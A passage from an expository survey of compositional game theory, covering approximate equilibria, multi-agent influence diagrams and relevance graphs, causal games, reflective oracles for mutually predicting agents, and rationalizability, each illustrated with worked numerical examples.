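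Software also has to handle inexact numbers. In his 2025 paper on approximation, Ghani relaxes an agent's rule so that it accepts any option that would be acceptable if each payoff changed by at most a small amount ε. For agents who choose at the same time from finitely many options, relaxing each rule and then joining the agents gives the same equilibria as joining them first and then relaxing the result. The order doesn't matter because testing a profile of choices uses different payoffs for each agent, so the adjustments never conflict. For agents who move in sequence, he could prove only that one set of equilibria contains the other.

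Other researchers have developed their own ways to join games. *Game Petri Nets* (2026) models large systems in which the outcome of one game determines which others can start. It presents this approach as complementary to open games, which describe how information flows inside a game.

In *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains*, Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues (2025) join the games that people play at different layers of a cryptocurrency system. One layer contains applications such as payment contracts, another passes messages around the network, and a third contains the *miners*, who decide which transactions to record. A contract that is safe when analysed alone can be unsafe when joined to the miners' game. For example, a contract might let one party claim a payment before a deadline and let the other take the money back afterwards. The second party can then bribe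 miners to ignore the claim until the deadline passes.

The bribe works only if every miner who records a block before the deadline is willing to wait for the bribe. Suppose short-sighted miners, who always take the best fee available now, have 2% of the computing power. Over 144 blocks, about a day on Bitcoin, there is roughly a 95% chance that at least one of them will record the claim. Avarikioti and colleagues calculate that a deadline of this length is safe against bribes of up to 36 times the claim's fee.

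## Can one agent be solved or replaced without redoing the rest?

Suppose a modeller solves a game with thirty agents and then replaces one of them. The other twenty-nine keep their decision rules, but their contexts may have changed, so choices that were acceptable before may no longer be. In the worst case, the modeller must solve the whole game again. Often, though, the modeller only has to recheck a few agents, and a diagram of the game can show which ones.

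### Influence diagrams

An *influence diagram* describes a decision problem using ovals for chance events, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. Arrows into a chance event or a payoff come from the things it depends on, while arrows into a decision come from the things the agent knows when deciding. Analysts have used these diagrams since the 1980s in place of decision trees, which can need a separate branch for every combination of events and choices.

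Koller and Milch's *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001; journal version 2003) extended influence diagrams to several agents, each with their own decisions and payoffs. In one example, Alice is considering building a patio, which would be worth more to her if a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard did not block the view of the ocean. She can poison the tree. Bob can't tell whether she has, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice then sees whether a doctor has come, but not how the tree is doing, and has to decide about the patio before the winter, when the tree may die.

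Each chance event in such a diagram has a table of probabilities, with one row for each combination of values of the things it depends on. A plan for a decision (which Koller and Milch call a "decision rule") has the same form, because it gives the probability of each option for each thing the agent might observe. The modeller can therefore put a plan into a decision's rectangle and treat the decision as another chance event. Once every rectangle but one has a plan, the diagram is an ordinary decision problem for one agent. The modeller can replace Bob's plan with another neighbour's by changing one table.

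### Who relies on whom

Changing the table is easy, but the other agents' plans may then no longer be the best ones for them. Koller and Milch say that decision A *relies* on decision B, and that B is *strategically relevant* to A, if changing the plan at B can change which plans are best at A.

Their test needs only the diagram, not the probabilities or payoffs. To find out whether Bob's decision relies on Alice's decision about poisoning the tree, we add a node for Alice's plan and connect it to her decision. We then check whether learning her plan could tell us anything more about Bob's payoff once we know his choice and everything he observes. Her plan affects the tree's survival only by making the tree sick, and Bob can already see whether it is sick, so his decision does not rely on hers.

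Alice's patio decision relies on Bob's plan, even though she sees what he did. A visit from the doctor means that the tree is sick if Bob calls only when it is, but the visit is no evidence of sickness if he calls every autumn as a precaution. The used-car buyer relies on the dealer's plan in the same way.

Koller and Milch prove that the test finds every case of reliance. It can also flag a case that doesn't arise with a particular game's numbers, but only if that case would arise with other numbers in the same diagram. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) extends the test to chance events. For example, the chance that poison makes the tree sick is irrelevant to Bob's best plan, since he can see whether the tree is sick.

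The *relevance graph* has a node for each decision and an arrow from each decision to every decision it relies on. In the market entry game, the only arrow runs from the entrant's decision to the incumbent's, because the incumbent sees the entrant's move before responding. When the players of Matching Pennies move at the same time, each player's decision relies on the other's, so the arrows form a loop.

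### Solving one decision at a time

If the relevance graph has no loops, the modeller can start with a decision that relies on no other, find the best plan for it, and put that plan into the diagram. The modeller can then move on to a decision that relies only on those already solved.

Suppose the tree gets sick with probability 0.8 if Alice poisons it and 0.2 if she doesn't. A healthy tree always survives the winter. A sick one dies with probability 0.9, or 0.5 if the doctor comes. Bob's payoff falls by 10 if the tree dies, and hiring the doctor lowers his payoff by 2. For Alice, building the patio adds 6 to her payoff if the tree dies and subtracts 2 if it lives, and poisoning the tree subtracts 1.

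| Decision, in order of solving | Expected payoffs | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bob: call the doctor? | Sick tree: −7 if he calls, −9 if not. Healthy tree: −2 if he calls, 0 if not | Call only if the tree is sick |
| Alice: build the patio? | Doctor came: 2 if she builds, 0 if not. No doctor: −2 if she builds, 0 if not | Build only if the doctor came |
| Alice: poison the tree? | 0.6 if she does, 0.4 if not | Poison it |

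Now suppose someone more afraid of being caught moves into Alice's house, and this person's disutility from poisoning the tree is 2. Poisoning then has a net value of −0.4, so the new neighbour leaves the tree alone. The modeller has to redo only the last row.

Suppose instead that Alice stays and the doctor's fee rises to 5. With a sick tree, Bob now gets −10 from calling and −9 from doing nothing, so he never calls. Alice can no longer learn about the tree by watching for the doctor, and she builds if she has poisoned the tree and not otherwise. Poisoning is now worth 2.76 to her, and leaving the tree alone is worth 0. She still poisons the tree, but the modeller has to redo both of her decisions to find that out.

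When the graph does have loops, the modeller solves decisions in groups. Koller and Milch divide the graph into *components*, where two decisions belong to the same component if each relies on the other, either directly or through a chain of other decisions. The components themselves never form a loop, so there is always an order in which to solve them. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every decision a temporary plan in which each option has some positive probability.
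2. Choose a component that relies on no unsolved component, and find an equilibrium among its decisions while the other plans stay fixed.
3. Replace the temporary plans in that component with the equilibrium, and repeat until no component is left.

The temporary plans give every observation some chance of occurring. In the entry game, the algorithm therefore solves for the incumbent's response to entry before solving for whether the entrant comes in, which rules out the empty threat to fight.

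### How much time this saves

Koller and Milch tested the algorithm on a game in which a road is built from north to south between plots of land. When the road reaches a plot, its owner decides what to build. The owner knows how suitable the plot is for different buildings, and can see what stands immediately to the north on both sides of the road. The payoff also depends on what the owners across the road and to the south will build, which the owner can't see. Each decision relies on those two owners' decisions but not on the ones to the north, so the components are pairs of plots that face each other. The algorithm solves the southernmost pair first and works north.

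A game with four owners, three kinds of building and three kinds of land has a tree with 6,561 end points and a payoff table with more than 10²⁷ entries. With 34 owners, the tree has 3⁶⁸ end points, or about 3 × 10³². Koller and Milch's program solved the 34-owner game in about an hour and 21 minutes on the computers of 2001, because it only had to solve 17 small games, one after another.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) reports a later test with up to nine agents. One agent wins only if everybody shows heads, and the others play Matching Pennies in pairs. Nobody sees anyone else's coin, so the game tree contains no smaller subgame that a program could solve first, but the diagram shows that each pair can ignore everyone else. With nine agents, finding an equilibrium was about a thousand times faster from the diagram than from the tree. This game suits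 the method unusually well. Hammond and colleagues say the two approaches take similar times when neither the diagram nor the tree has separable parts.

If everyone relies on everyone else, there is only one component and the algorithm saves no work. Koller and Milch use a standard solver for each component and leave open whether a program could also exploit the structure inside it. When a component has several equilibria, the algorithm picks one, and a different choice can change the answer for every decision that relies on that component. The diagrams are also a poor fit for games in which one choice determines which later choices exist, because a simple influence diagram can then be exponentially larger than the game tree.

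The proof that the algorithm works also assumes *perfect recall*, which means that agents remember all their earlier choices and observations. The phone company lacks perfect recall if its charger department doesn't know which socket the phone will have, and it can then get stuck with the old connector. If the department does know, the company can first choose the charger that matches each socket, and then compare 1 for the old socket with 2 for the new one.

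Hammond and colleagues use a weaker condition, *sufficient recall*, which requires only that each agent's own decisions form no loop in the relevance graph. It guarantees that the game has an equilibrium in which agents randomise separately at each decision. Without it, such an equilibrium may not exist.

### Do the others know about the replacement?

Replacing an agent can mean two things, depending on whether the other agents find out before they choose their plans. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and can go to university before applying to a firm that sees the degree but not the temperament. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university reduces it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard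 worker away. In one equilibrium, the worker always goes to university and the firm hires only graduates, so the worker's average payoff is 3.5.

Suppose a lottery now sends half the workers to university, whatever their temperament. If the firm knows about the lottery, it learns nothing from a degree. The firm gains 0.5 on average by hiring everyone and loses 0.5 by rejecting everyone, so it hires everyone, and the worker's average payoff rises to 4.25. If the firm doesn't know, it keeps hiring only graduates. Workers who lose the lottery then get nothing, and the worker's average payoff falls to 1.75.

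Hammond and colleagues represent both cases in one diagram by adding a node for each plan, with arrows into it from whatever the agent takes into account when choosing the plan. A replacement that everyone knows about changes one of these nodes, and its effects spread along the arrows to other agents' plans. A replacement that nobody knows about changes only the decision itself. Predicting the effects of either replacement requires arrows that show causation, not just correlation.

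The agents in these *causal games* need not be maximisers. Each decision has a "rationality relation", which takes the other agents' plans and the game's probabilities and payoffs, and returns the plans that the agent might adopt. The relation is close to a selection function, but it must always return at least one plan. If an agent makes the same choice whatever happens, the modeller can replace any other agent without reconsidering that choice.

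Who relies on whom also depends on how strict the standard for an acceptable plan is. Under ordinary Nash equilibrium, the incumbent in the entry game relies on the entrant, because a plan to fight is acceptable if the entrant stays out but not if it enters. Under the stricter standard that a plan must be best after every possible move, the incumbent must plan to accommodate entry whether or not the entrant enters, so the modeller can solve the incumbent's decision without first solving the entrant's.

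Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, build a game from a causal model, where each move is an intervention on one of the model's variables. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) applies causal games to military deterrence. It treats the adversary's move as a decision with its own payoff, so an analyst can work out how the adversary would respond to a change of policy.

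Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that standard multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) can't in general represent agents who have different beliefs about which game they are playing, or about each other's beliefs. All these diagrams have this limitation, which matters for agents built separately.

### Replacing an agent with a similar one

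A relevance graph shows which agents need a second look after a replacement, but not how much their choices will change. If the new agent is nearly the same as the old one, a modeller might hope that the equilibria are nearly the same as well. Ghani's relaxed rules, which allow for small errors in the payoffs, make this question precise. For a rule s and a context k, the relaxed rule is

Tε s(k) = {x : x is in s(k′) for some context k′ within ε of k},

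where "within ε" means that the two contexts differ by at most ε at every option. With finitely many options, the relaxed version of argmax accepts exactly the options whose payoffs are within 2ε of the best. The factor of two arises because we can raise one option's payoff by ε and lower all the others by ε.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other does. Raising the payoff of C by ε and lowering that of D by ε narrows this gap by 2ε. If ε is below 0.5, C still earns less than D, so each player accepts only D and the only equilibrium is (D, D). At ε = 0.5, C can tie with D against either move by the other player, so each player accepts both moves and all four profiles are equilibria.

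We get the same answer by approximating the game as a whole. For (C, C), change the payoff table so that Row gets 2.5 from either move when Column cooperates, and Column gets 2.5 from either move when Row cooperates. No payoff has changed by more than 0.5, and (C, C) is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the new table. This is an instance of Ghani's result for simultaneous choices from finitely many options, which in symbols is

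Tε(s ⊗ t) = Tε s ⊗ Tε t,

where ⊗ is the Nash product.

He uses relaxed rules to measure how far apart two agents are. The distance between two rules is the smallest ε for which each rule, relaxed by ε, accepts everything the other accepts in every context. For example, a maximiser that misjudges each payoff by at most 5 is within 5 of an accurate one. An agent that always defects behaves exactly like a maximiser in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is infinitely far from one because the distance also covers games where defecting lowers its payoff by a million.

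If each agent in a simultaneous game is replaced by one within ε of it, the new joined rule is within ε of the old one. The errors don't add up, so the bound doesn't depend on the number of agents. If the original agents were maximisers, then in any equilibrium of the new system, no agent could gain more than 2ε by switching on its own.

### Why sequences are harder

When one agent acts after another, the theory also requires that the function passing consequences back to earlier agents not magnify differences. The values it returns for two outcomes can differ by no more than the outcomes themselves do. A 10% commission on a later agent's sales meets this condition, but a bonus of ten times the sales does not, because any error about the sales would become ten times as large for whoever receives the bonus. Ghani warns that without this condition a system's behaviour could become chaotic.

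Even with this condition, he proves only that every approximate equilibrium of the whole sequence is an equilibrium between the relaxed agents. He doubted that the reverse could be proved, and a small example shows that the reverse can fail. A client gives a builder one of two briefs, and the builder then chooses between three jobs and charges the client the fee.

| Job | Fee | When the builder plans to do it |
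|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | After the first brief |
| B | 0 | After the second brief |
| C | 2 | Never |

Suppose the client gives the first brief, so the builder does job A. The builder could have earned 1 more from job C, and the client could have saved 1 with the second brief. If we check each agent separately and let each fee change by up to 0.5, both choices can be optimal. The builder's choice is optimal if A and C both pay 1.5, and the client's is optimal if A and B both cost 0.5. But each fee is both the builder's income and the client's cost, so making both choices optimal with one list of fees requires changing some fee by at least 1. This conflict can't arise in a simultaneous game, because each agent has its own payoffs.

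Replacing parts of a sequence can therefore change the whole by more than any one part changed. Ghani says that the increase is still bounded, which would let a modeller allow for errors, but he leaves the details to later work.

### Similar rules, different behaviour

Ghani first meant to study options close to the best option, but the mathematics worked less well, so he studied payoffs close to the best payoff instead. His theorems therefore limit how much an agent can lose by its own choice, but they don't guarantee that the system's behaviour stays similar.

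Changing ε from 0.49 to 0.5 increases the number of equilibria in the Prisoner's Dilemma from one to four. In Matching Pennies, where choosing the wrong coin also lowers a player's payoff by 1, the same change increases the number of equilibria in definite choices from zero to four. Even a change of rule that is small compared with the payoffs can add an equilibrium. Suppose mutual cooperation still gives each player 2, but mutual defection gives each only 0.01, and a lone defector gets 2.01 while the other player gets 0. Defecting is then better than cooperating by 0.01, so two exact maximisers still defect and get 0.01 each. If we relax both players by 0.005, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, and it gives each player 200 times as much as mutual defection.

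The bound also doesn't limit how much one agent's small error can reduce another's payoff. In the entry game, suppose a price war still gives the entrant −1 but gives the incumbent 0.99, almost as much as the 1 it gets by accommodating. An incumbent that is an exact maximiser accommodates, so the entrant comes in and gets 1. An incumbent relaxed by 0.005 could fight instead. Fighting would lower its own payoff by only 0.01, but the entrant would get −1 instead of 1, so an entrant that expects a fight stays out. The incumbent then keeps the market to itself and gets 2, twice as much as the exact maximiser.

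## Can an agent predict others that are predicting it?

In every model so far, the modeller stands outside the game, decides which parts of the world are agents, and finds each agent's context by holding the others' strategies fixed. An agent inside the world has to work out its own context. If its surroundings include other agents, it has to predict them, and they may be trying to predict it.

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) set out to build an agent that can predict others that are predicting it, without treating those others as special. They point out that classical game theory gives a full list of the players in a game, although real players are physical objects, like rocks and clouds. Their agent uses a model of its environment to work out what each of its options would lead to, then picks the best. The model represents any rival in the environment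 in the same way that it represents the weather. This is close to Stalnaker's view that other people's acts are more facts about an uncertain world, but here the agent has to be defined exactly in mathematics.

### Why ordinary programs fail

Suppose two computer programs play Matching Pennies. Each has unlimited time and memory and a copy of the other's source code. Neither uses randomness, so each program's choice of heads or tails is determined.

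If the matcher and its opponent each try to predict the other by running the other's code, neither program ever shows a coin. The matcher starts by running the opponent's code, which starts by running the matcher's code, and so on without end. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking himself what Westley expects him to think.

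Two deterministic programs playing Matching Pennies can't both predict correctly and both play to win, however good their method of prediction. The game has no equilibrium in definite choices, so whichever sides the two programs were going to show, one of them would predict that it was going to lose and switch. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore, who wrote in 1987 that a machine cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

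Extra computing power doesn't solve the problem either. In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions. A halting oracle answers whether any given ordinary program will eventually stop, which no ordinary program can work out in general. With a halting oracle, the matcher could find out what any ordinary program will do. But if the opponent has a halting oracle too, it is no longer an ordinary program, so the matcher's oracle doesn't answer questions about it.

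No oracle can correctly predict every program if programs can use the oracle. One counterexample is a program known as the liar: "Ask the oracle whether I will return 1. If it answers yes, return 0. If it answers no, return 1." Either answer is wrong because the program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

### An oracle that can answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues escape the contradiction by having the oracle answer questions about probabilities, and by letting it answer some of them at random. Programs in their theory return 0 or 1, and they can toss coins and consult the oracle. A question consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether the probability that M returns 1 is greater than p. If we write P(M) for that probability, an oracle is *reflective* when it meets two conditions:

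- If P(M) > p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If P(M) < p, the oracle always answers no.

If P(M) is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle can answer yes with any probability. Each answer is independent of the others, even when the question is the same. M may consult the oracle, so the oracle's answers help determine the probabilities they describe.

Now suppose the liar asks the oracle whether the liar returns 1 with probability greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the liar returns 1 with probability 1 − a.

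- If 1 − a is above one half, the oracle must always answer yes. Then a = 1, and the liar never returns 1.
- If 1 − a is below one half, the oracle must always answer no. Then a = 0, and the liar always returns 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so 1 − a must be exactly one half. The oracle answers the liar's query by tossing a fair coin, and the liar returns 1 half the time. If another program queries whether this probability is above 0.49, the oracle always answers yes, and if the threshold is 0.51, it always answers no. The oracle therefore reveals the liar's exact probability but not its output on any particular run.

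The oracle's yes and no answers can have unequal probabilities. If a liar queries the oracle about 0.7 instead of 0.5, the liar must return 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle answers yes with probability 0.3.

The two conditions don't always determine the oracle's answers. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself returns 1 with probability greater than one half, then returns 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle could always answer yes, always answer no, or give either answer with equal probability, and each of these would be consistent. There are therefore many reflective oracles, and they give different answers about programs like this one.

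To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine a table that lists a probability of yes for every question and a probability of returning 1 for every program. We can work out revised tables from any such table. The listed probabilities for programs determine how the oracle should answer, and the listed answers determine what each program does at its next step. A reflective oracle corresponds to a table that is one of its own revisions. An extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists. Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

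### Making a decision with one question

The agent follows *causal decision theory* (CDT), the view that an agent should judge an option by what choosing it would cause. Its model of the world is a program that contains the agent itself. To find out what an option would cause, we replace the agent's output in this program with that option and leave the rest of the program unchanged. The resulting function is the agent's context.

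Suppose that the agent has two options, numbered 0 and 1, and that its utilities lie between 0 and 1. It writes a short program, E, with three steps:

1. Run the model of the world with option 1 in place of the agent's choice, and call the resulting utility u₁.
2. Run it again with option 0, and call the resulting utility u₀.
3. Return 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and otherwise return 0.

If U(1) and U(0) are the expected utilities of the two options, then

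P(E) = (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2.

P(E) is above one half when option 1 is better, below one half when option 0 is better, and exactly one half when they are equally good. So the agent asks the oracle whether P(E) is above one half, and takes option 1 if the answer is yes and option 0 if no.

In Fallenstein and colleagues' example, an agent receives $20 for option 0 and $15 for option 1. If each dollar is worth 0.01 of utility, P(E) is (0.15 − 0.20 + 1)/2 = 0.475. Because this is below 1/2, the oracle must answer no, so the agent chooses option 0 and gets $20. If the two options are equally good, the oracle can answer at random, but either choice then maximises expected utility. An agent with more than two options can compare the first two, then compare the winner with the third, and so on.

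The agent asks one question about E and acts on the answer, without running E. If the world contains a rival built the same way, the rival also asks one question and stops, so the endless loop of simulations never starts.

The agent could instead use the oracle to estimate U(0) and U(1) to any precision, and then choose the larger. Wyeth and colleagues explain that this would not handle ties, because the agent cannot establish that two numbers are equal from estimates, however close. Ties matter in games like Matching Pennies, where players are willing to randomise only if both options are equally good.

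### How Nash equilibrium follows

Let two of these agents play Matching Pennies. Option 1 is heads, and a win is worth 1. Let x be the probability that the matcher shows heads and y the probability that the opponent does.

For the matcher, heads is worth y and tails is worth 1 − y, so P(E) = (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y. The matcher therefore asks whether the opponent shows heads more than half the time. For the opponent, heads is worth 1 − x and tails is worth x, so the same calculation gives P(E) = 1 − x, and the opponent asks whether the matcher shows tails more than half the time.

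If y is above one half, the matcher always gets the answer yes, so x = 1. The opponent then always gets the answer no, so y = 0, which is a contradiction. If y is below one half, then x = 0 and y = 1, again a contradiction. So y must be one half. If x were above one half, the opponent would never show heads, and if x were below one half, the opponent would always show heads. Neither fits y being one half, so x must be one half too. Every reflective oracle therefore makes both agents show heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

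In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always gives a player 1 more than cooperating. If defecting is option 1 and we divide the payoffs by 3 to fit them between 0 and 1, P(E) is (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3 for both players, whatever the other does. The oracle must answer yes to both, so both defect. They would do so even if their programs were identical, because each agent varies only its own move when it compares its options. Agents that follow other decision theories may not reason this way.

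Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that when any number of these agents play a game, the probabilities with which they choose their options form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its two conditions on the agents' questions. Under those conditions, an agent that consults the oracle must take whichever of its two options is strictly better, and can take either if they tie. Nash equilibrium requires the same of each player, because a player that randomises can give positive probability only to options that are best for it.

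Conversely, every equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are fractions comes from some reflective oracle. We first fix the oracle's answers to the agents' questions to match the equilibrium probabilities. Fallenstein and colleagues' existence theorem then lets us fill in the remaining answers so that they meet the conditions. The answers we fixed also meet them, because the agents' behaviour is an equilibrium. In an online forum summary (*Forum Digest*), jessicata (2015) calls this a one-to-one correspondence, which is slightly too strong because two oracles can give the same answers about one game but different answers about other programs.

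*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extends the result to agents that act in sequence and obtains subgame-perfect equilibria. In the market entry game, the oracle's answers must lead the incumbent to accommodate an entrant, which rules out equilibria that rest on an empty threat to fight.

The construction also explains randomised strategies differently. All the randomness in the agents' choices comes from the oracle's answers to questions about ties. The agents don't decide to randomise, and their own programs toss no coins. Fallenstein and colleagues compare this to an idea discussed by James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, that an option is *self-ratifying* if it still looks best once the agent takes into account that it is choosing that option. Choosing heads against an opponent who predicts well is evidence that the opponent has predicted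 heads, which makes tails look better, but choosing to toss a coin gives the agent no such reason to switch.

### How much of the equilibrium is in the oracle?

The oracle already contains an equilibrium, so this derivation shows less than it may seem to. Fallenstein and colleagues show the connection between the oracle and equilibrium for any finite set of questions, provided that the programs involved ask only questions from the set and ask a limited number of them. They construct a game with one player for each question, in which the probability that a player chooses option 1 is the probability that the oracle answers yes to that player's question. Any Nash equilibrium of this game gives a set of answers that meets the two conditions.

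For the liar's question, the game has three players. The main player gets ½ for option 0. For option 1, it should get the probability that the liar returns 1, which is one minus the main player's own probability of choosing option 1. An ordinary payoff table can't contain a player's own probabilities, so the game adds a second player who copies the first. The main player then gets 1 for option 1 if the copier chooses 0, and nothing if the copier chooses 1. A third player keeps the copy accurate by playing a version of Matching Pennies against the copier. In the only equilibrium, the main player chooses each option half the time, as the liar's question requires.

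So the theorem proves only that if an agent can get accurate predictions about a world that contains other predictors, it only has to maximise, and needs no theory of games or list of players. The theorem doesn't explain how separate agents could find an equilibrium from scratch.

### One oracle for everyone

The agents must all consult the same oracle, because different reflective oracles can lead to different choices. Suppose that meeting is worth 1 to each of the two strangers who want to meet in New York. If option 1 is going to Grand Central, P(E) for each stranger is the probability that the other goes there. A reflective oracle can send both to Grand Central, send both to the Empire State Building, or have each of them toss a fair coin.

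Suppose the first stranger has an oracle that sends both to Grand Central, and the second has one that sends both to the Empire State Building. Both oracles are reflective, so each gives correct answers about programs that consult it. But each oracle's answers are about two strangers who both consult it, and these strangers consult different oracles. They therefore go to different places, each certain that the other will be there.

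Separate oracles cause no problems in Matching Pennies or the Prisoner's Dilemma, because every reflective oracle gives the same answers there. They do cause problems in games with several equilibria, where agents most need help coordinating. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might be reasonable for people who share a culture or for the parts of a single mind. It is also reasonable when one agent uses the same oracle to model both itself and its surroundings.

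When agents share an oracle, the oracle determines which equilibrium they play, and none of the agents chooses it. In the version of the market entry game where neither company sees the other's move, one reflective oracle has the entrant come in and the incumbent accommodate, so each company gets 1. Another keeps the entrant out. The incumbent then gets 2 whether it plans to fight or to accommodate, so the oracle can break the tie with any probability. If it makes the incumbent fight with a probability above one half, coming in has a negative expected payoff for the entrant, so the entrant stays out. The companies run the same programs in both cases, but the second oracle's way of breaking the tie gives the incumbent 1 more and the entrant 1 less.

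The post *cooperative oracles introduction* proposes choosing deliberately among reflective oracles. In its example, each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and 1 is best for both players. Picking an oracle that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off would not narrow the choice if every possible program counted. For every program with a utility function, another has the opposite one, so any change makes some program worse off. The proposal therefore ignores third parties that the players' programs never query. It can only choose among answers that are already consistent, so it would not help two CDT agents in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only consistent result.

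### Can anyone compute such an oracle?

No program can compute a reflective oracle outright. Suppose a program could calculate, to within one third, the probability that the oracle answers yes to any question. We could then write a new liar that calculates the oracle's answer to the question about the liar, instead of asking for it, and does the opposite. This liar uses no randomness, so the oracle must answer its question with a definite yes or a definite no. A calculation accurate to within one third can tell these apart, so the liar would always contradict the oracle.

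However, Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses about each answer that gets closer and closer to the right one, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Their program puts all possible questions in a list and searches as follows:

1. At stage k, propose answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ.
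2. Run the programs in those questions for k steps each, and check whether the results so far contradict the proposed answers.
3. If they don't, move on to the next stage, which adds a question and allows only small changes to the earlier answers. If no proposal at the next stage passes the check, go back and try a different one.

Each stage has only finitely many proposals, so the program can revise its choice for any stage only finitely many times. The answers eventually settle, and the resulting oracle is reflective. Equilibrium strategies for any computable game are therefore limit-computable too.

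Wyeth and colleagues point out that not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. Reflective oracles can differ in how they treat programs that may run forever. If a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle can treat it as returning 1 with any fixed probability from 0.3 to 0.5. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) uses this freedom to turn every such program into a complete set of predictions.

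In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) see this freedom as a drawback, because the oracle's arbitrary choices affect what agents predict. They define an alternative oracle that answers questions about only one predictor, which averages the predictions of all programs and can give simpler programs more weight. This oracle doesn't assign the missing probability to either answer, but it works only if programs limit how many questions they ask. It may not be unique either, so agents that use it may still need to agree on which version to consult.

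Agents could share an oracle by each running the same search program, since they will eventually get the same answers. Their designers would have to agree beforehand on the order of the questions and on which proposals to try first. Until the search settles, two agents that have run it for different lengths of time can have different answers, and neither can tell whether the search has settled. The agents must also know each other's programs from the start, while most real agents have to learn about their opponents by watching them play.

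## Do agents with their own beliefs end up in equilibrium?

A strategy profile that every agent's rule accepts is an equilibrium by definition, but agents who reason and learn separately may never reach one. Agents who share a reflective oracle do, but only because the oracle gives each of them correct predictions of the others. Other agents have to form their own beliefs, which can be wrong.

### Are beliefs about the others enough?

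Kadane and Larkey (1982) argue in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that a player should treat a game like any other decision, assigning probabilities to the others' moves and picking the option with the highest expected payoff. Levi (1998) explains in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* that on their view no standard of rationality determines which probabilities to assign. Whether the other players are rational, and whether they expect the player to be, are questions of fact. Players can therefore follow this advice perfectly and still not reach equilibrium.

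Wyeth and colleagues support this view with the game of rock, paper, scissors, where the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. But a player who has noticed that an opponent usually picks rock has good reason to pick paper.

Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that this approach ignores important information about the players, who are rational and expect each other to be. He added that equilibrium theory can help a player form sensible expectations even about opponents who are not fully rational.

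Such beliefs are also hard to define. Decision theorists usually define a person's probability for an event through bets. If you are indifferent between getting £1 if it rains and having a 30% chance of getting £1, your probability for rain is 30%. Aumann and Dreze (2005) point out in *Assessing Strategic Risk* that this definition doesn't work for an opponent's moves, because offering a player a bet on those moves can change the game.

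In their example, Row chooses top or bottom and Column chooses left or right. Each gets 1 at top-left, 7 at bottom-right and nothing otherwise, so each will probably expect bottom-right. If Row is then given a bet that pays 8 if Column chooses left, and Column a bet that pays 8 if Row chooses top, top-left becomes worth 9 to each player, while bottom-right is still worth 7. Neither bet changes anyone's best response, because a player who wins the bet gets the 8 whichever option they chose. But bottom-right is no longer the obvious choice, so the bets may have changed the beliefs they were supposed to measure.

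Aumann and Dreze do without the bets. They ask a player to compare only the strategies and outcomes already in the game, and lotteries over them. If these preferences are consistent in the usual ways, the player maximises expected utility under some set of probabilities for the opponent's moves. The economist Peter Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* (1996), instead adds an exact copy of the player, who can bet on the game but can't affect anyone in it. He credits this device to Battigalli. Mariotti, in *Decisions in games* (1997), doubted that axioms for a single decision-maker could justify this kind of reasoning in games at all.

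This difficulty also limits the method of finding an agent's decision rule by putting the agent in different environments. Any other agents in the environment who know about the change may change their behaviour too.

### What common belief in rationality rules out

Harsanyi's objection matters more the more the missing information narrows a player's beliefs. In 1984, Bernheim and Pearce independently worked out what follows if the players are rational, believe that the others are rational, believe that the others believe this, and so on. They called the strategies consistent with these assumptions *rationalizable*. To find them in a two-player game, we delete every strategy that is worse than some alternative (which can be a random mixture of strategies) whatever the other player does. We then repeat this in the smaller game until nothing is left to delete.

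Sometimes this leads to equilibrium. One example is the two companies that sell the same product at a price of 12 minus the total number of units they make, with no production costs. Whatever its rival does, a company earns more by making 6 units than by making any larger number. Each company therefore expects the other to make at most 6, so it should make at least 3 itself. If each expects the other to make at least 3, it should make at most 4.5, and if each expects at most 4.5, it should make at least 3.75. Repeating these steps rules out every quantity except 4 units each, which is the equilibrium.

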